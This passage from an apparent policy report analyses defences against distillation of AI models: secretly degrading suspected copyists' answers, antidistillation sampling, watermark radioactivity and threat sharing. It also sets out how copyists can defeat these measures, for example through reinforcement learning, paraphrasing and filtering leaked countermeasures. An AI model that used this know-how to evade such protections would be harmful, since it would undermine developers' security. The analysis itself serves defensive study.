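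The agencies advise companies not to tell suspected copyists about the changes, because they could then switch to another account. Copyists who don't know keep paying for material that is worth less. But safety researchers and outside evaluators should know about the changes.

Developers already do some of this. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) cites a March 2026 leak of Claude Code's source code, which revealed that Anthropic's API had been adding fake tool definitions to the instructions in some sessions. These would contaminate any training data a copyist collected from those sessions. The leak also shows that a secret countermeasure can become public, and copyists can then filter it out.

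A simpler approach is to refuse to answer questions in a dangerous field. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attempt to copy Claude Fable 5's hacking skills failed because the model's safeguards blocked cybersecurity questions. Honest security specialists get the same refusals, but they can at least see that they were refused and use another model.

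### What altered answers do to a copy

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine ways of changing a model's answers. A 14-billion-parameter teacher answered 10,000 prompts, and Jiang altered the answers before training a 7-billion-parameter student on them. The table shows the strongest version of each change, with scores in percent.

| Change to the answers | Student's maths | Student's coding | Maths answers as users received them |
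|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Reword them freely | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| Make 30 percent of them wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Cut them off after 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Remove the working | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Wrong answers hurt users far more than they hurt the student. Only removing the working seriously damaged the student, which ended up worse at maths than before it had copied anything. Nothing reduced its coding score by much.

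Removing the working from a finished answer shouldn't change whether the answer is right, so the fall from 78.4 to 12.6 percent in the last row suggests that Jiang's software often removed or garbled the answer as well. If so, the experiment overstates both the harm to users and the damage to the student. Jiang also chose a student that was already capable. If it learned little from the copied answers, spoiling them couldn't do much harm.

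Other researchers change how the teacher chooses its words. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, adds a term to the teacher's usual log-probability for each possible next token v:

new score(v) = log p(v | c) + λ h(v)

Here p is the teacher's usual probability, c is the text so far, and h(v) estimates the harm to a student of learning token v. The developer calculates h with a small stand-in for the copyist's model, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. In the earlier example, the teacher continued with "patch" 70 percent of the time and "fix" 20 percent, and either word would suit the reader. If λh is 1 for "fix" and 0 for everything else, "fix" rises to about 40 percent and "patch" falls to 52 percent.

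In practice, readers do notice the method's effects. Libon and colleagues report that it cuts a student's accuracy on school maths problems by about 40 percent, but also lowers the teacher's by about 20 percent. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the method can make a model switch languages in the middle of its reasoning.

The 40 percent figure also depends on the copyist being rather passive. When Libon and colleagues let the copyist tidy up the answers and ask more questions, the student recovered most of the loss at the weaker settings. Developers would struggle to forbid the extra questions, because honest users also ask again when they get more wrong answers.

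Javaheri and colleagues tested what happens when the copyist trains the student model further with reinforcement learning, as a serious developer probably would. They used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher model's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. After the extra training, students from the two weaker settings did almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, which made the teacher too poor for anyone to want to use. They also found that hiding a model's reasoning behind summaries gave little lasting protection. The student models had at most 3 billion parameters and were trained only on maths, so the results may not hold for large models or for coding.

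Two newer methods have better reported results. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) mixes writing styles in the teacher's reasoning, and students trained on that reasoning still did worse after a paraphrasing program reworded it. But the program was an older one, and a copyist could use a modern language model instead. *ADS-C* (2026) distorts the probabilities that an image classifier returns with each label, which lowered students' scores by 13 to 30 percentage points without changing the answer that users see. But a copyist can ignore the probabilities and learn from the labels, and most language model APIs no longer return full probabilities.

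The defenses in most of these studies alter every user's answers, while the agencies want only suspects' answers altered. A developer that targets a few accounts can make much stronger changes without harming its other customers. But the advisory warns that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. If a model normally solves 80 percent of a set of coding problems, someone copying it would need about 330 problems to notice a drop to 70 percent with reasonable confidence, and about 30,000 to notice a drop to 79 percent. A campaign that sends millions of requests a day can run either test, so changes subtle enough to escape notice for long will probably do little damage.

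### Customers suspected by mistake

The Next Web objects that with every false alarm, an ordinary customer gets worse answers and has no way to know. SecureWorld adds that publishing the advice may leave honest heavy users wondering whether this is happening to them. Buyers whose resellers secretly swap in a cheaper model face much the same problem.

One reply is that the changes are meant for requests that are very likely malicious, which is how *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the recommendation. But the advisory's own summary uses only the word "suspected", a much lower bar. In the earlier example, only 18 percent of one detector's flags were correct, so a company that acted on all of them would have secretly given worse service to more than four honest customers for every fraudulent one.

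Another reply is that the altered answers stay correct, so altering a customer's answers by mistake does less harm than closing their account by mistake. This is true for someone who only wants a sum, but less so for a company that pays for careful reasoning about a contract or a drug interaction, because shallower reasoning is more likely to miss something. Customers whose accounts are closed can also complain, which is how the developer finds out that its detector is wrong, while customers who don't know their answers were altered have no reason to complain.

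The exception for safety researchers is sensible but hard to apply. Independent researchers often use ordinary accounts and send thousands of odd prompts, much as someone trying to copy the model would. If a developer secretly weakened the answers they received, they might publish results that understate what the model can do. But a company can't exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, since fraudsters already exploit Anthropic's programmes for security researchers.

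A developer could reduce these problems by disclosing in its terms that it may alter answers, having a person review each case within a few days, and never altering answers to medical or legal questions. It could also tell wrongly suspected customers afterwards what happened and refund them. None of this would reveal the detection method. For most suspects, though, openly asking for identification or closing the account seems fairer, and the measured effects of altering answers are too weak to justify doing it secretly on a large scale.

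### Watermarks that survive copying

A watermark may help prove that someone copied a model, though it doesn't prevent the copying. Anthropic began watermarking text from new Claude models in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" would do equally well. Claude normally uses a random number to choose between such words. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the number. The words still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether a long text fits the pattern.

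Anthropic found no effect on quality when it tested the watermark, which contains nothing that identifies the user. The watermark is weak where the model has little choice of words, as in statements of fact and especially code. It can also be unreliable in several older Claude models if the customer changes the settings that control randomness, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

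A student model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the watermark's pattern, an effect researchers call radioactivity. *TextSeal* (2026) uses this effect to detect distillation, and *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) designs the pattern so that students learn it more readily.

The best published results come from Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*. They collect a suspect model's answers and measure how closely these resemble the teacher's text under the real key, and under hundreds of decoy keys that the teacher never used. The chance of a match at least this good in an innocent model is:

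p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / (number of decoys + 1)

If the real key ranks above all 999 decoys, p is 0.001. At that threshold, the researchers' test caught 79 percent of student models when the watermark used the shortest stretch of preceding text, and 45 percent when it used a longer one. The previous best method caught 29 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. The test still worked after the researchers compressed the student models or trained them further with reinforcement learning, but more training on clean text could weaken it.

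These student models had at most 8.2 billion parameters and learned mainly maths. The disclosed campaigns concentrated on coding, where Claude's watermark is weakest, although reasoning written out in words should carry more of it. A match also can't show how the developer got the text, some of which might come from public web pages that people wrote with Claude's help. An accuser would still need account records or other evidence to prove that someone broke the rules.

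The watermark's advantage over every response in the first table is that it stays in the text when somebody sells it. A developer can test the finished model for the watermark even if it had no reason to suspect an account and close it.

### What ordinary threat sharing achieves

Computer security companies have exchanged indicators for decades, with mixed results. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li et al., 2019) compared dozens of threat feeds and found that most had few entries in common. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared two leading paid services and found that, even for 22 hacking groups both tracked, the overlap averaged only 2.5 to 4 percent. Indicators that appeared in both reached the slower service about a month later on average.

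Low overlap between feeds means a company learns a lot by adding another one, which is an argument for sharing. It also suggests that each feed misses most indicators. If two services find indicators independently and one has 4 percent of the other's, it has probably found about 4 percent of the total. The true coverage may be higher, because the services have different customers and look in different places. After a month, the address of a transfer station would be useful only for searching old logs.

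In September 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported on CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing programme, the US government's main channel for automatic exchange. The number of indicators shared through it had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. The inspector general also criticised CISA for having no plan to recruit and keep contributors. An exchange among six AI developers could be just as fragile if one or two of them supply most of the warnings.

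Neither study measured whether companies that received more indicators suffered fewer successful attacks. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid services and found that these customers cared less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time. By that standard, a well-explained warning about one campaign could be more useful than a feed of ten thousand addresses.

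### The evidence from AI

There is some evidence that AI developers' warnings help. Partners' observations supported some of Anthropic's February attributions, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that sharing has helped members make their models safer. But the Forum gives no figures, and it has an interest in presenting its work as a success.

Copying continued after Anthropic published its findings and began sharing indicators. According to SecureWorld's account of the advisory, Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both released after February. Anthropic's counts were also far higher in the summer than in February.

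These counts are a poor test of whether sharing works, though, because they include only what providers detect. If warnings help Anthropic find campaigns it would have missed, its published totals go up. The campaigns might also have been larger without the warnings. The steep fall in copied data that Anthropic estimated in October is more encouraging, but the estimate concerns the company's own defences and doesn't isolate the effect of warnings.

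### Why the gap between models is a poor measure

The gap between Chinese and American models is a poor measure of whether these efforts work, because it could stay narrow for reasons other than distillation. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies extracting capabilities from American models, but she treated distillation as one part of a wider competition.

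The gap also depends on chips, researchers, published techniques and the pace of American releases. If sharing halved the data that Chinese companies could copy, but those companies gained access to more computing power in the same months, the gap might not change. It could also narrow because an American company held back its best model.

Even ending distillation completely might leave the gap narrow, because distillation may have contributed little to the Chinese models. Any effect would also come late, since a company can train on data it collected months earlier.

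A narrow gap between distilled and American models on popular benchmarks may also overstate what the copyists gained. Axios reports that the White House believes distilled models only appear to match American ones.

### How copyists adapt

When people copying a model lose one route to it, they usually try the next easiest option. Replacing accounts or switching providers takes little effort, and checking answers for signs of tampering takes a bit more. If those options fail, they may have to stop collecting data directly.

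One alternative, which Martindale considers harder to stop, is to buy other people's conversations, as SenseTime did. These come from thousands of users with real problems, so they show no repeated template or burst of activity. The developer can try to shut down the proxies that keep the records, look for its watermark in finished models, or warn customers that a proxy may sell what they write.

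Purchased conversations seldom include a model's full reasoning and cover only what users happened to ask, so a buyer who wants a thousand worked solutions to one kind of hacking puzzle can't count on finding them. If sharing indicators pushes copyists from targeted collection to second-hand conversations, it has made copying harder, even though copying continues.

Copyists may also move to companies that receive no warnings, or to models whose weights anyone can download. The Forum members' figures would then improve even though the total amount of copying stayed the same.

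### Measurements that would show an effect

Several figures would say more about sharing than the gap between models does, and providers could publish most of them without helping attackers.

| Measurement | Sign of success | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from one provider's warning to another's response | Falls from weeks to hours | Companies may act quickly on bad warnings |
| Accounts that a recipient finds only because of a warning | Many per warning | The recipient might have found them later anyway |
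| Answers a campaign collects before the provider stops it | Falls | Providers can't count the campaigns they miss |
| Overlap between two providers' independent findings | Rises | Copying each other's lists also raises it |
| Price of access through transfer stations | Rises towards the official price | Official discounts and free credits affect it too |
| Accounts that providers restore after a complaint | Stays low | Customers can't complain about changes they don't notice |
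| Ability of a test student trained on altered answers | Stays low after further training | Small students may behave differently from large ones |

The price of resold access is especially useful because outsiders can check it. If false accounts became much harder to open and keep, the transfer stations' usual discount of 70 to 90 percent should shrink.

The Forum could test the effect of warnings directly by delaying some of them at random. Suppose it had 60 warnings about distillation, sent 30 immediately and held the other 30 for a week. If operators collected an average of 200,000 answers from the recipients that week when the warning was immediate and 500,000 when it was delayed, prompt sharing would have prevented about 300,000 per warning. Campaigns vary so much in size that 60 warnings might be too few for a clear result. The Forum should leave out warnings about stolen weights or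 malicious software, because a week's delay could do serious harm.
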